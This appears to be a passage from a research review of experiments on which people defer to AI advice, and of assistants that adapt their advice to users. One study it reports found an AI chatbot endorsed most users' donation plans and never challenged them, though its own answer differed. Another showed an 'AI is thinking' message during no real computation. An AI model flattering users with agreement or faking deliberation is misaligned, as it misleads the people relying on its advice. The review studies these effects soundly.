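A different personality trait was associated with deference in each experiment, and the evidence for both is thin. The p-values were 0.032 for agreeableness and 0.035 for openness, and neither would remain significant after correcting for testing five traits. If none of the five traits had any effect and the tests were independent, there would still be about a 23% chance that at least one would look significant at the 5% level. Yazan and colleagues also measured personality with only ten questions, two per trait, which makes real associations harder to detect.

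Attachment style, meaning a person's lasting expectations of those they depend on, may capture something that the Big Five miss. People high in attachment anxiety worry about rejection, and people high in attachment avoidance are uncomfortable with closeness. Shu, Jia and He (2026), in *Who Listens to AI?*, ran a judge-advisor experiment in which 196 people in China guessed a stranger's weight from a photograph, with advice from either an AI or a human. People with higher attachment anxiety gave more weight to the AI's advice, but anxiety was not significantly related to the weight people gave human advice. People high in avoidance showed no clear preference for either.

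In a second experiment, with 248 people, the researchers tried to put participants briefly into a secure, anxious or avoidant frame of mind, and found the same pattern. This helps to rule out some other difference between anxious people and everyone else as the explanation, but it also means that a passing mood could produce the effect. Shu and colleagues suggest that AI advice appeals to anxious people because it carries no risk of social rejection. They warn that such people may adopt wrong suggestions, but the experiments measured how far people moved towards the advice, not whether this helped them. Guessing a stranger's weight is also very different from the personal problems where fear of rejection would matter most.

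### Education, and the difference between asking and relying

Education has been a poor predictor of who defers. In the event-planning study, how closely people followed the AI's advice was unrelated to their education, age, gender or type of work, and the UK trial of personal advice also found no effect of education or gender. Colombatto and colleagues also asked participants, at the end, how capable and helpful they thought generative AI was, how comfortable they were relying on it, and how much control they felt when using it. None of these ratings significantly predicted how closely people had followed the advice.

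Those beliefs did predict whether people asked for advice. People asked about 9 percentage points more often for each extra point they gave the AI on a seven-point scale of how helpful it was for planning these events. Men asked slightly less often than women, and education made no significant difference.

Colombatto and colleagues conclude that asking for AI advice may depend on general beliefs about AI, while relying on it depends on judgments made in the moment. Their data support this, though the momentary judgments also had small effects. On a 0-to-1 scale, the similarity between a person's plan and the advice was 0.02 higher when their confidence in the AI before an event was one standard deviation higher, and 0.03 lower when their confidence in themselves was one standard deviation higher.

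The null results for relying are informative, but they come only from the 184 people who asked for advice at least once. That group excludes some of the people least willing to defer, and a sample of that size would often miss a correlation below about 0.2.

Their second experiment randomly assigned 146 of 300 people to receive advice on two of the four events. Among plans by people who received this advice without asking, 25% were more than 80% similar to it, compared with 53% among plans by people who had asked for advice in the first experiment. The second version of the advice had more gaps, which may explain part of the difference. But the comparison suggests that people who ask for advice are more willing to follow it, and that asking is itself partly a sign of deference.

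The distinction between asking and relying also helps clarify a dispute about AI literacy, meaning knowledge of how AI works and how to use it. *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) reports seven studies that measured literacy with factual tests or national figures on AI skills, rather than by asking people how much they knew. People who knew less were more receptive to AI. Undergraduates with lower scores were keener to use AI for their assignments, and in another study lower scorers had used AI more over the previous six months. The pattern also held across 27 countries.

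People who knew less about AI were more receptive to it, even though they thought it less capable and less ethical, and feared it more. Of 301 people in an online survey, 64% expected the opposite, that knowing more about AI would make people want to use it more, and so did all 36 executives whom Tully and colleagues asked at a European insurance company. The researchers suggest that AI seems magical to people who don't know how it works, and that the resulting awe makes them want to use it. If so, the relationship should hold only for tasks that seem to need human qualities, such as judging how funny a joke is. When the researchers described tasks that don't, people who knew more were more receptive.

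In the flood-barrier experiment, by contrast, people who rated their own AI literacy higher were more likely to side with the assistant, by roughly 9 percentage points per standard deviation (standardised coefficient 0.18). They also rated the assistant's competence lower (−0.14). Pitts and colleagues found no link between students' self-rated AI literacy and their reliance.

These results conflict less than they seem to. Yazan and colleagues asked people how familiar they were with seven AI-related terms, and the answers may partly measure confidence. People who feel at home with AI may feel able to use its arguments without being taken in by them, which would explain why they follow an adviser they don't rate highly. Tully and colleagues measured whether people wanted to use AI or had used it, not whether they moved towards a particular recommendation. Judging a flood budget probably seems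 more like calculation than like humour or empathy, so Tully and colleagues' theory would predict that people who know more about AI are more receptive to it on that task.

Whether people who understand AI rely on it more or less could therefore depend on the task, on whether researchers test knowledge or ask people to rate their own, and on whether they count asking for advice or relying on it. An experiment could separate these by giving the same people a knowledge test and a self-rating, then letting them ask for advice on both kinds of task and measuring how they use it. None of the three teams did this, so it isn't yet safe to assume that the relationship goes in either direction.

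### Is there a stable disposition to defer?

The results for personality and education are weak, so people may not have a general readiness to follow AI advice. Within one sitting, though, people clearly differ in a consistent way. In the event-planning study, the 200 participants asked for advice on 81% of the events. If everyone had been equally likely to ask each time, about 86 would have asked all four times and probably none would have never asked. In fact, 126 always asked and 16 never did.

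Maier and colleagues report the strongest figure, with stable differences between people making up 82% of the variation in requests for complete answers that their model did not otherwise explain. In a standard model for yes-or-no choices, this means that if a typical person asked for the answer to half of the exercises, someone one standard deviation more inclined to ask would do so about 98% of the time, and someone one standard deviation less inclined about 2%. Most people therefore asked either nearly always or hardly ever. But this result comes from one kind of exercise in one session, and a person who decides at the start to get through an experiment quickly would look just as consistent.

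It is less clear whether people's tendency to follow advice is stable over time. Karvelis, Hauke and colleagues (2024), in *Test-retest reliability of behavioral and computational measures of advice taking under volatility*, tested 39 healthy adults in Basel twice, two weeks apart. On each of 153 trials, participants predicted the result of a lottery from a chart of the true odds and a video of a human adviser, who was sometimes helpful and sometimes misleading. The researchers measured stability with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 if everyone gets the same score both times and close to 0 if scores in one session don't predict scores in the other. It was below 0.5 for how often people followed the advice, which the researchers class as poor, and 0.61 for accuracy.

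A low figure doesn't necessarily mean that people changed. Karvelis and colleagues simulated participants who followed exactly the same rules in both sessions, and found that random variation in their choices alone substantially lowered the reliability of the model's estimates. Practice explained a little more. A large part of the variation remained unexplained, and may reflect moods or other passing states. The task also differs from most uses of an AI adviser, since participants had to work out the intentions of a person who might be deceiving them. This is the closest available evidence on change over time, but it is limited because it comes from only 39 people and a human adviser.

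Noisy measurement also affects how to read the earlier results. Suppose a single session measures a person's readiness to defer with a reliability of 0.4, and a personality questionnaire has a reliability of 0.8. A true correlation of 0.5 between the two would then show up as only about 0.28, because

observed correlation = true correlation × √(0.4 × 0.8)

An experiment needs about 100 people to have a good chance of detecting a correlation of that size, and many would miss it. The true associations with personality could therefore be moderate even though the measured ones are weak. Testing each person more often would make the measure more reliable. If one session has a reliability of 0.4, the average of four sessions has a reliability of about 0.73.

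The biggest gap in the evidence is whether people who defer on one task also defer on others. Shaw and Nave used one type of puzzle, Maier and colleagues one type of exercise and Yazan and colleagues one decision, each in a single sitting. *Advice from artificial intelligence*, a 2024 review, notes that researchers don't know how far different measures of advice-taking agree with each other, even for human advisers, and calls for studies in which people make a series of decisions in different domains. The flood-barrier experiment gives some reason to doubt that the measures agree. Agreeableness and self-rated AI literacy predicted whether people changed their decision, but neither predicted how much confidence they lost in the experts, although the same conversation had prompted both changes.

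Current evidence suggests that a person's readiness to defer is partly a habit that lasts for at least a session and partly a response to the task, the adviser and how sure they feel of their own answer. Nobody has yet shown that people who copy answers to fraction exercises are also more likely to move their savings on a chatbot's recommendation. A score from one experiment predicts fairly well how a person will treat the same adviser on the same task for the rest of the hour, but much less well how they will treat another adviser a month later.

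## Do culture, politics and trust in AI predict who defers?

Groups may differ in how readily they defer to AI, even if nobody can predict what one person will do next month. If people in one country, or supporters of one party, ignore good AI advice because they distrust AI, they will fall behind others who have the same adviser. Opinion surveys make this seem likely, since many people say they dislike AI and their number is growing.

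### What surveys can and can't tell us

In May 2026, 39% of US adults thought AI did more harm than good, up from 31% in 2025, and 79% did not trust businesses to use it responsibly. These figures come from a Bentley–Gallup survey of 3,270 people, quoted in Dejan's *Invisible AI*, which a marketing firm produced. *People really hate AI but not as much as Iran—or Democrats* (Angelo, 2026) reports that an NBC News survey two months earlier also found strong dislike of AI.

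*The More People Learn About AI, the More They Want It Out* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Americans' dislike of AI has grown along with their familiarity with it. In Britain, 42% of people deliberately limit how much AI they use, according to King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026). Roar News' *The Imminent Burst* adds that the survey covered 2,055 adults and that people with experience of AI were not necessarily comfortable with it.

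These surveys measure attitudes, not reliance. People who say they dislike AI may be thinking of jobs, data centres or the rights of artists, none of which affects whether a particular answer is right. The British respondents who limited their use did so largely because of privacy and security concerns. The 42% figure describes behaviour, but only how often people consult AI, and someone who uses it twice a month may follow its advice as readily as someone who uses it every day.

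### The same advice in different countries

To compare deference between countries, researchers would have to give people in each country the same advice on the same task and record what they did with it. Few experiments do this, and most cross-country research measures something other than deference.

*The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) asked 634 people in the US, Germany and Australia and 205 in China to choose between imaginary AI systems for medical, financial or educational use. Their choices show which systems they would prefer, but not whether they would follow the systems' advice. The Chinese participants came from a different recruitment website, so any difference between them and the others could be due to who signs up to each site.

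*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) varied how human-like an AI seemed to 2,400 people in the US, Germany, Japan, India, Egypt and Brazil. The effects on trust and engagement differed between countries, but only about 100 people in each country saw each version. That is enough to reliably detect an effect of 0.40 standard deviations within one country, about as large as the effect of the "algorithm" label in the experiment where people guessed a stranger's weight. To be detected as reliably, a difference between two countries' effects would have to be about 0.57 (0.40 × √2). Detecting a difference of 0.2 would take almost 800 people per version in each country.

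*AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* (2026) comes closest to comparing reliance. Japanese and American participants received AI drafts in two styles. "High-context" drafts left much for the reader to infer, as is common in Japan, and "low-context" drafts were more direct. The researchers measured how much of each draft people kept.

| | High-context draft | Low-context draft |
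|---|---|---|
| Japanese participants | 90.4% | 86.9% |
| American participants | 93.7% | 94.5% |

Japanese participants kept significantly more of the AI's email draft when its style suited their culture. Americans also kept more of the draft that suited theirs, but the difference was small enough to be chance. Averaged over both styles, Japanese participants changed about 11% of the text and Americans about 6%. Both groups kept most of the AI's wording even when the style was foreign to them. But an email has no single right answer, and keeping a draft saves work, so we can't infer that the same people would differ in how they follow advice on money or health.

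### Three explanations for differences between countries

The Japanese participants kept less of the AI's text than the US participants, although researchers usually class Japan as more collectivist, meaning that people tend to put the family or group before the individual. People in collectivist societies might be expected to defer more to AI if they are more used to following others' guidance. But two countries are too few to show whether collectivism affects deference, especially in a task about writing style.

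Advice can also suit some cultures better than others. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on ten personal dilemmas, such as an arranged marriage or a duty to one's parents, on behalf of users from ten countries. It compared the advice with each country's responses to the World Values Survey. On a five-point scale, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than local values would predict. An Indian who rejects such advice more often than an American might therefore be rightly judging that it suits them less well, rather than being less willing to defer. When users wrote in their native language, Claude's advice became more collectivist, while Gemini's became more individualist.

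Experience may also matter, if people come to trust and follow AI as they get used to it. To test part of this, Yotam Margalit and Shir Raviv randomly assigned more than 1,500 workers to receive tasks from either a human manager or an algorithm. King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (2026) reports that, weeks later, having had an "AI boss" had barely changed workers' views on using AI in government decisions. Factual information about AI changed those views much more. This experiment also measured attitudes rather than reliance. Frequent users followed ChatGPT's advice slightly more closely in the event-planning study, and so did experienced users in the UK trial of personal advice, but neither study assigned experience at random.

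People may also judge AI by the institutions behind it. In a retirement investment experiment described in *Advice from artificial intelligence*, people's use of AI advice depended on how trustworthy and expert they thought the firm providing it was. However, Greubel and colleagues found that disclosing a bank's interest did not weaken the influence of the chatbot they tested. Neither experiment compared countries, so it is unclear whether people defer more to AI where they trust companies and governments more.

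### Politics and gender

Within the US, two lines of research seem to disagree about whether conservatives or liberals are more receptive to AI. *Conservatives are more receptive to AI-generated recommendations than liberals, study finds* (Dolan, 2025) describes six studies by Iman Paul and colleagues with more than 1,500 people. Conservatives were more likely than liberals to accept AI recommendations for films, music and recipes, but only when the recommendations seemed to match their past choices. The gap also disappeared when the service was new to them. Conservatives' stronger preference for consistency and resistance to change statistically accounted for the difference. In a Facebook campaign for an AI-generated playlist, people in conservative-leaning areas also clicked more often, though the researchers did not know how each person voted.

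Gertjan Verdickt and Francesco Stradi found the reverse when they showed 3,600 people in the US forecasts for the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. According to the University of Auckland's *Do investors trust AI for stock market predictions?*, people believed human analysts most, analysts working with AI next, and AI alone least. Democrats, women and people who knew more about AI responded more to the AI forecasts than others did. Calling the system "ChatGPT" did not make people trust it more.

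| | Films, music and recipes | Stock market forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| What the advice drew on | The person's own past choices | Information about the market |
| Was there a right answer? | No, it was a matter of taste | Yes, though nobody knew it yet |
| What researchers measured | Accepting a recommendation or clicking on an advertisement | Response to a forecast in an imagined situation |
| Who responded more | Conservatives, if the advice matched past choices | Democrats, women and people who knew more about AI |

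A conservative who accepts a playlist based on their own listening is mostly deferring to their own taste, while someone who believes a stock forecast has to trust the AI about something they can't check. So the two results are compatible, and neither is good evidence that supporters of one party are generally more deferential. Both are also limited as evidence on reliance, because many of the recommendations in the first set of studies were hypothetical, and Verdickt explains in Quartz's *When it comes to investing and planning your financial future* that the 3,600 participants only imagined they were getting advice.

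Women responded more than men to the forecasts, but the UK trial of personal advice, the Kenyan trial and the event-planning study found no clear difference between men and women in how far they followed AI advice or gained from it. Women's greater response may have more to do with money than with AI. Verdickt suggests that men are more sceptical because they are overconfident about their financial abilities, and notes that human advisers often give women worse recommendations, such as products with higher fees, which would give women a reason to welcome an alternative. But if women do follow AI financial advice more, the advice they follow may also differ slightly from men's, since the chatbot that Choukhmane and colleagues tested recommended fewer shares to women.

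People who knew more about AI responded more to its forecasts. This fits the theory of Tully and colleagues, since forecasting an index doesn't seem to need human qualities.

### Does trust predict what people do?

Country and party are supposed to affect deference partly through trust, so it matters whether people who trust AI more also follow it more. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people each checked eight claims, such as whether a windmill can ever produce the energy it took to build. An AI judged each claim true or false, and was wrong about half of them. Participants could open two documents the AI had used, then chose whether to use its verdict or do more research.

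Participants used 73% of the right verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones. They told right from wrong much better than people in Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiments, where those who opened the chat accepted most answers, right or wrong. Having the evidence one click away probably helped, as 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim. They could also send a doubtful claim for more research without working out the answer themselves.

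People who trusted the AI more used its verdicts more often (correlation 0.425), and trust accounts for about 18% of the variation between people in how often they did so. People with higher trust also used the evidence documents less (−0.29) and the AI's explanations more (0.26).

However, the main correlation is doubtful. Warren and colleagues showed three groups of participants different kinds of explanation, and report a negative correlation between trust and following the AI in each group (−0.35, −0.17 and −0.35). An overall correlation can be positive when every group's is negative, but only if the groups differ a lot. Here the type of explanation accounted for less than 2% of the variation in how often people followed the AI, so differences between groups could have produced an overall correlation of at most about 0.13. The reported overall correlation is larger than that, so some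 of the published figures must be wrong. If the minus signs are the mistake, the three groups imply an overall correlation of about 0.3.

Warren and colleagues measured trust after the task, as Shaw and Nave did, so some of the association may come from reliance affecting trust.

Three investment experiments by Musso and Kappes, psychologists at City St George's, University of London, suggest that distrust affects something other than how far people follow advice. The experiments involved more than 1,250 people and appeared in *Personality and Social Psychology Bulletin*. Antipov (2026) describes them in a Russian-language news report, *Ненавидите нейросети? Это не мешает им влиять на ваш кошелёк*. Participants first said whether they would rather get financial advice from a person or an AI, and most chose a person. They then decided how much to invest, with real money at stake, were randomly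 given advice from a human or an AI, and could change the amount.

In all three experiments, AI advice moved people about as much as human advice did. In the one experiment that also examined trust, people who trusted AI less were more likely to prefer a human adviser, but AI advice influenced them no less. The researchers suggest that people often dislike AI for reasons that have little to do with the quality of a given recommendation. They did not test whether the advice was profitable, so the experiments don't show who gained from it.

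*AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* (2025) reports a similar pattern from three experiments with 1,176 people, who also had money at stake. Participants followed ChatGPT's investment recommendations more often than a financial professional's and were more satisfied with them. Yet when they could choose their adviser, a majority chose the professional. Participants' preference for AI advice weakened when they could watch how their investments were doing.

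Other evidence, including the meta-analysis that the American Marketing Association summarises, suggests that it still matters whether advice comes from a human. HEC Paris' *Adding a human touch makes the AI financial advice more persuasive* (2025) describes field and online experiments with a large German savings bank in which AI advice persuaded people more when a human was also involved. These findings differ from those of Musso and Kappes partly because preferring one adviser to another is not the same as moving towards a recommendation one has already read.

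Distrust can also show up as caution. In an experiment in *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, people took longer to accept advice from an algorithm than from a human, but agreed with both equally often, so a study that recorded only the final decisions would have found no difference. The researchers modelled each decision as gathering evidence until there is enough to decide, and found that people needed more evidence when the advice came from an algorithm.

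### Trusted advisers that change nothing

High trust doesn't guarantee influence either. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody. The study had 572 participants, including the human advisers.

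People rated the AI as much more trustworthy than the human advisers (by 0.92 standard deviations) and more convincing (by 0.91). But the average donation was £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The AI may still have had an effect. By a rough calculation from the published figures, it could have lowered donations by as much as £10 or raised them by about £1, compared with no advice.

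The transcripts help to explain why people trusted the AI without being influenced by it. The AI endorsed the person's plan in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers, and never openly challenged a plan. When it suggested an amount, the average was £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. Yet when the researchers asked the same model the donation question directly, it gave the full £97 to charity all 20 times. In conversation, it adapted to the person it was advising. The amount people had planned to give accounted for roughly two-thirds of the variation in what they finally gave.

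People also rated advisers who agreed with them as less manipulative, whether the adviser was human or AI, so some of the trust people report may be a response to agreement. The experiment compared trust in two kinds of adviser, so we can't tell from it whether the people who trusted the AI most changed their donations most.

### Losing out by not asking

The investment experiments suggest that people who distrust AI may lose more by not consulting it than by rejecting what it recommends. Suppose good advice is worth £1,000 to anyone who follows it. In a trusting group, 80% ask an AI adviser and 60% of those follow its advice, so the average gain is £480. In a distrustful group, 40% ask and 54% of those follow it, so the average gain is £216. Raising only the share of the distrustful group's askers who follow the advice to 60% would increase its average gain to £240, while raising only the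 share who ask to 80% would double it to £432.

This example assumes that distrustful people follow advice nearly as readily as others once they have it, and not all the evidence supports that. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, trust predicted both opening the chat and accepting its wrong answers. In the event-planning study, people who received advice without asking copied it less closely than people who had asked. Musso and Kappes's experiments are a better test for financial decisions because they put real money at stake and gave everyone advice, including people who would not have chosen an AI. But they cover only one kind of decision.

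People who distrust AI may also consult it more than their attitudes suggest. Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, interviewed eight computer science graduate students, who trusted teaching assistants more than AI but asked AI more often because they could do so at any hour without being judged. Eight interviews are too few to show how common this is, but Kappes describes a similar pattern among young people, who use AI more than older people do while viewing it more negatively. In the experiments that offered a choice, a human adviser was as easy to reach as the AI, but in everyday life human advisers are often expensive or unavailable.

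How much people lose by not asking AI for advice depends on their alternatives. Someone who distrusts AI may lose little if they can pay a good financial adviser, but someone equally distrustful who can't afford one may get no advice at all, so the same attitude hurts poorer people more.

Not asking can also protect people when the advice is bad. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, gave 3,132 people in five experiments difficult questions designed so that the AI's answer would be wrong. Participants could always decline to answer, but with AI available they almost never did. They were right about a third as often as people without AI, while their confidence nearly doubled. People with a financial incentive to be accurate sought and followed the AI's advice less, but still declined to answer far less often than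 people who had no AI.

The effect was the same whether people requested the AI's answer or just saw it on the screen. Distrust therefore protects people from bad advice only if it keeps them from seeing it. When search engines and email programs show AI suggestions unprompted, people who would never have asked see them too. This could close much of the gap between people who trust AI and people who don't if the suggestions are good, but distrustful people lose their protection if the suggestions are bad.

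## Can an assistant adapt its advice to how readily a user defers?

If an assistant presents the same advice to everyone in the same way, users who defer readily are exposed to its mistakes, while those who ignore it gain little. It could instead estimate how readily each user defers, from a questionnaire or past decisions, and use that estimate to choose when to show advice, how to explain it and how confident to sound. Several teams have tested parts of this idea.

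### When adaptation would help and when it would hurt

Suppose an assistant normally shows its recommendation next to each question. Grace accepts 95% of right advice and 85% of wrong advice, while Henry accepts only 30% and 20%. The assistant now makes Grace answer before it shows her the advice. Henry still sees the advice at once, but with evidence he can check. Suppose Grace then accepts 80% of right advice and 40% of wrong advice, and Henry accepts 65% and 35%.

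If both are right 60% of the time alone, and their errors are independent of the AI's, the formula for yes/no tasks gives these gains from advice, in percentage points:

| AI's accuracy | Grace, standard | Grace, adapted | Henry, standard | Henry, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 6.9 | 12.4 | 3.6 | 9.6 |
| 80% | 20.2 | 20.8 | 7.2 | 16.6 |
| 95% | 33.6 | 29.2 | 10.8 | 23.7 |

Henry gains from the evidence at every level of accuracy, and he gains more as the adviser improves. Answering first nearly doubles Grace's gain with the weakest adviser but reduces it by more than 4 points with the strongest. It makes her miss an additional 15% of the cases where only the AI is right and prevents her errors in 45% of the cases where only she is right. At these rates, answering first stops helping her once the AI is right about 82% of the time. An assistant therefore needs information about its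 own accuracy, as well as the user's deference, to decide whether to restrain someone like Grace.

### Finding out who defers

Personality predicts deference poorly, so a questionnaire would be the easiest way to sort users but not a reliable one. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) found that each person's rate of overreliance stayed stable throughout a session but correlated only marginally with the Big Five traits and need for cognition. The paper suggested that a system could learn a user's habits as the person works.

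Ordinary behaviour reveals only slowly how readily someone defers, though, because a person who accepts right advice may have checked it or just copied it. Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2025) got round this in *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making* by using probe questions, on which the AI deliberately gives a wrong recommendation. Their 147 participants played doctors who had 20 minutes to treat as many fictional aliens as possible, and each alien was a logic puzzle with several possible medicines. The AI usually recommended the best medicine, but sometimes a mediocre or wrong one. The researchers labelled the half of participants who most often followed these poorer recommendations "overreliers".

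After two probes, a statistical model put 92% of people in the correct half, compared with 50% by guessing. Response times, general reliance on the AI and personality scores did not improve the prediction. Easy probes worked better than hard ones because many careful people also follow the AI on hard questions.

A few probes can do this only if people's habits differ widely. If ready followers accept wrong advice 80% of the time and others 20%, a single probe sorts 80% of people correctly, and a majority vote over three probes sorts 90%. If the rates are 60% and 40%, three probes sort only 65%. The 92% therefore suggests sharply different habits, like those in the event-planning study. It may also slightly overstate the method's accuracy, because the model had to predict overreliance during the first ten minutes, which seem to have included the probes.

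Swaroop and colleagues' data support their preference for probes over questionnaires, because the traits linked to overreliance differed between experiments. In their first experiment, overreliers scored lower on need for cognition and openness. In a second, with 526 people, neither difference was significant, but overreliers were more agreeable and less neurotic. They also scored lower on actively open-minded thinking (willingness to consider opposing views), which the first experiment had not measured.

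Probes are harder to use outside the laboratory, because the designer must know the right answer and a deliberately wrong recommendation about medicine or savings could do harm. They suit training exercises and jobs such as screening airport baggage, where organisations already plant test items to keep staff alert.

Another option is to ask users often how much they trust the assistant. Srinivasan and Thomason (2025), in *Adjust for Trust*, had participants rate their trust in an AI from 0 to 10 after every question. They also tried to infer these ratings from the record of who had been right and wrong. The best of five methods reached a correlation of about 0.5 with the actual ratings, and none reliably identified moments of very high or very low trust. An assistant that has only the record of past answers would often misjudge the user's trust.

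### Choosing when to show the advice

For their second experiment, Swaroop and colleagues used earlier data to design a different schedule of advice for each type of user. Overreliers saw the AI's recommendation before answering when it was certain, and saw no recommendation when it was uncertain. Other users nearly always saw the recommendation before answering, but saw it afterwards on easy questions where the AI was certain. Unlike in the example of Grace and Henry, the researchers protected overreliers by withholding uncertain advice rather than delaying all advice.

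The researchers used two probes, which took about six minutes, to sort each of the 526 participants into one of two types. They then randomly assigned people to receive the advice schedule for their own type, the schedule for the other type, advice before every answer, or a random mix of advice before the answer, advice after it and no advice. The table shows people's accuracy minus the AI's, in percentage points.

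| Schedule | Overreliers | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Designed for their own type | +3 | +5 |
| Designed for the other type | −3 | +8 |
| Advice before every answer | −3 | +9 |
| Random mix | −10 | +9 |

The matched schedule helped overreliers by 6 to 13 points, and each difference was statistically significant. For everyone else, the differences between schedules could be due to chance, although people on their own type's schedule took about 11 seconds longer per question than those on the other type's. Across all participants, matching did not significantly improve accuracy.

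The table also gives reason to doubt that matching was needed. If the researchers had given everybody the schedule designed for overreliers, the overreliers would have scored +3 and the others +8, which is at least as good as matching. Withholding doubtful advice helped the people who would have followed it and did the others no detectable harm. An assistant could withhold such advice from everyone without knowing anything about its user.

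The assistant would, however, need to identify when its advice was doubtful. The experiment made this unrealistically easy by treating the AI as uncertain exactly when its recommendation was wrong. A real system's confidence only partly matches its correctness, so it would withhold some good advice and show some bad advice.

In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) used a program to choose when and how to help participants. Participants chose the better of two exercise plans for a fictional person, for example someone obese who wanted to become more flexible. The program could give an explanation alone, a recommendation with an explanation, a recommendation on request, or no help. It learned from the decisions of 142 people who had received these options at random.

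The program distinguished 64 situations by the topic of the question, whether the AI was right, how well the person had done so far, and whether their need for cognition was high or low. With four forms of help, that makes 256 combinations. Each of the 142 people made 24 decisions in the part of the study that varied the help, so the program had only about 13 decisions per combination to learn from.

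Even so, in two further experiments, with 316 and 964 people, those whose help the program chose to improve accuracy made more accurate decisions than people given any other kind of support, whether their need for cognition was high or low. Harvard SEAS, the engineering school where the team worked, reports that in many cases person and AI together outperformed both the person alone and the AI alone. A version of the program that aimed to teach people the task did better than the accuracy version only in the first experiment, and only for people with low need for cognition.

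These gains have the same weakness as Swaroop and colleagues' result, because the program again had information about whether the AI was right. Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic. Their comparison groups lacked this information, so the experiments can't separate the benefit of adapting to the person from the benefit of holding back wrong answers.

Need for cognition may also be a poor way to decide who should get advice on request. Buçinca and colleagues found that people with low need for cognition rarely asked for advice, so an assistant that waited for them to ask would leave many without help. But in Shaw and Nave's puzzles, people with low need for cognition opened the chat more often. A rule learned on one task could therefore be wrong for another.

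### Changing the explanation as trust changes

Srinivasan and Thomason provide better evidence that adapting to the user matters, because they also tested giving everyone the same help throughout. Each participant answered 30 questions. Graduates chose between two answers to school science questions, and medical doctors diagnosed patients from lists of symptoms. The procedure matched that of the judge-advisor experiment, except that participants also saw the AI's confidence and learned the right answer after each question.

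Trust strongly predicted whether people accepted the AI's advice. When doctors' trust was low, they rejected 68% of the AI's correct diagnoses, compared with 40% at other times. When their trust was high, they accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% at other times. These figures cover only cases where the doctor and the AI initially disagreed.

The researchers then changed the explanation to counter each tendency. When trust was 4 or lower, the AI added three or four sentences supporting its answer. When trust was above 8, it added reasons why its answer might be wrong. Each version of the experiment had 30 graduates or 20 doctors per group.

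When trust was low, supporting explanations reduced underreliance by 13–31%, depending on the task, and raised accuracy by 10–19%. When trust was high, counter-explanations reduced overreliance by 10–23% and raised accuracy by 8–20%. Supporting explanations worked less well when people saw them on every question, and they made the doctors less accurate. Constant counter-explanations also helped less, perhaps because people stopped reading them closely.

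Srinivasan and Thomason repeated the science task with a real language model, Llama-3.1-8B, and 30 people in each group:

| | Standard advice | Advice adapted to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected right advice when trust was low | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Followed wrong advice when trust was high | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Correct final answers when trust was low or high | 58.4% | 67.8% |

The comparison covers only moments when trust was very low or very high, and the explanations could have changed how often such moments occurred and for whom. The groups were small, and participants had to wait 15 seconds after a supporting explanation appeared, so some of its benefit may have come from the pause. Participants also learned the right answer every time, which rarely happens when people ask about a career or an investment. The design assumes that very high trust is a problem, but Srinivasan and Thomason note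 that it may not be when the AI is far more accurate than the user, as in the example of Grace with the strongest adviser.

They adapted to trust as it rose and fell during a session, rather than to a stable tendency to defer. This may be an advantage if readiness to defer depends heavily on the task and the moment, but it requires the user to keep reporting their trust.

None of these systems adjusted how confident the AI sounded to suit the user. Srinivasan and Thomason came close by displaying "AI is thinking" for 10 seconds when trust was low, although the AI did no extra thinking. The message did not reduce underreliance. Sounding surer to reluctant users and less sure to those who readily defer would also weaken the link between the AI's confidence and its correctness. *Beyond Accuracy* found that link very useful to people deciding whether to follow the AI.

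### Users change in response to the assistant

An assistant that adapts to how readily a user defers also changes the conditions that produced that habit. Swaroop and colleagues saw signs of this among people who were not overreliers. Those who were soon moved to the assistance schedule chosen for their type later followed 41% of the AI's wrong recommendations, while those who kept getting a random mix followed 18%. The researchers suggest that the varied mix taught people to check the AI's answer, whereas always getting advice before answering led some to copy it and others to ignore it.

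The same problem affects systems that learn by trial and error which help suits each person. In *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies*, Bhatt, Chen and colleagues (2025) built Modiste, which tries forms of support such as expert consensus or a language model's prediction and favours those that work for the individual. They found it useful when users benefit from support on the tasks. Srinivasan and Thomason object that this method assumes people will keep responding to a form of support in the same way, when each good or bad experience may change their trust in it.

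### Matching an assistant to personality

Adapting to how readily a user defers is different from adapting to their personality or taste. An assistant that is outgoing with outgoing people may please them without affecting how well they use its advice.

Matching explanations to personality would work only if personality predicted how people use explanations. An earlier experiment on classifying hate speech found no such link, and its researchers warned of a "rabbit hole of personalization". In *Explain it Like I'm Me*, Khadar, Timma and colleagues (2025) set out to check that result with better measures. They asked 149 people to predict whether eight individuals in a 1994 census earned more than $50,000 a year, first alone and then with an AI's prediction and a chart showing how much each fact about the individual contributed to it.

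On average, people changed 34% of their predictions. Consistent with the original finding, personality, demographics and experience with AI, each analysed as a group, did not significantly predict how often people changed their minds or how often they did so wrongly.

Khadar and colleagues then looked for curved relationships. People who scored higher on a test of AI knowledge less often relied on the AI inappropriately. Moderately conscientious people also seemed to gain the most confidence from the AI. Some of these patterns are probably due to chance, because the team looked for them after the planned analysis had failed and tested many combinations.

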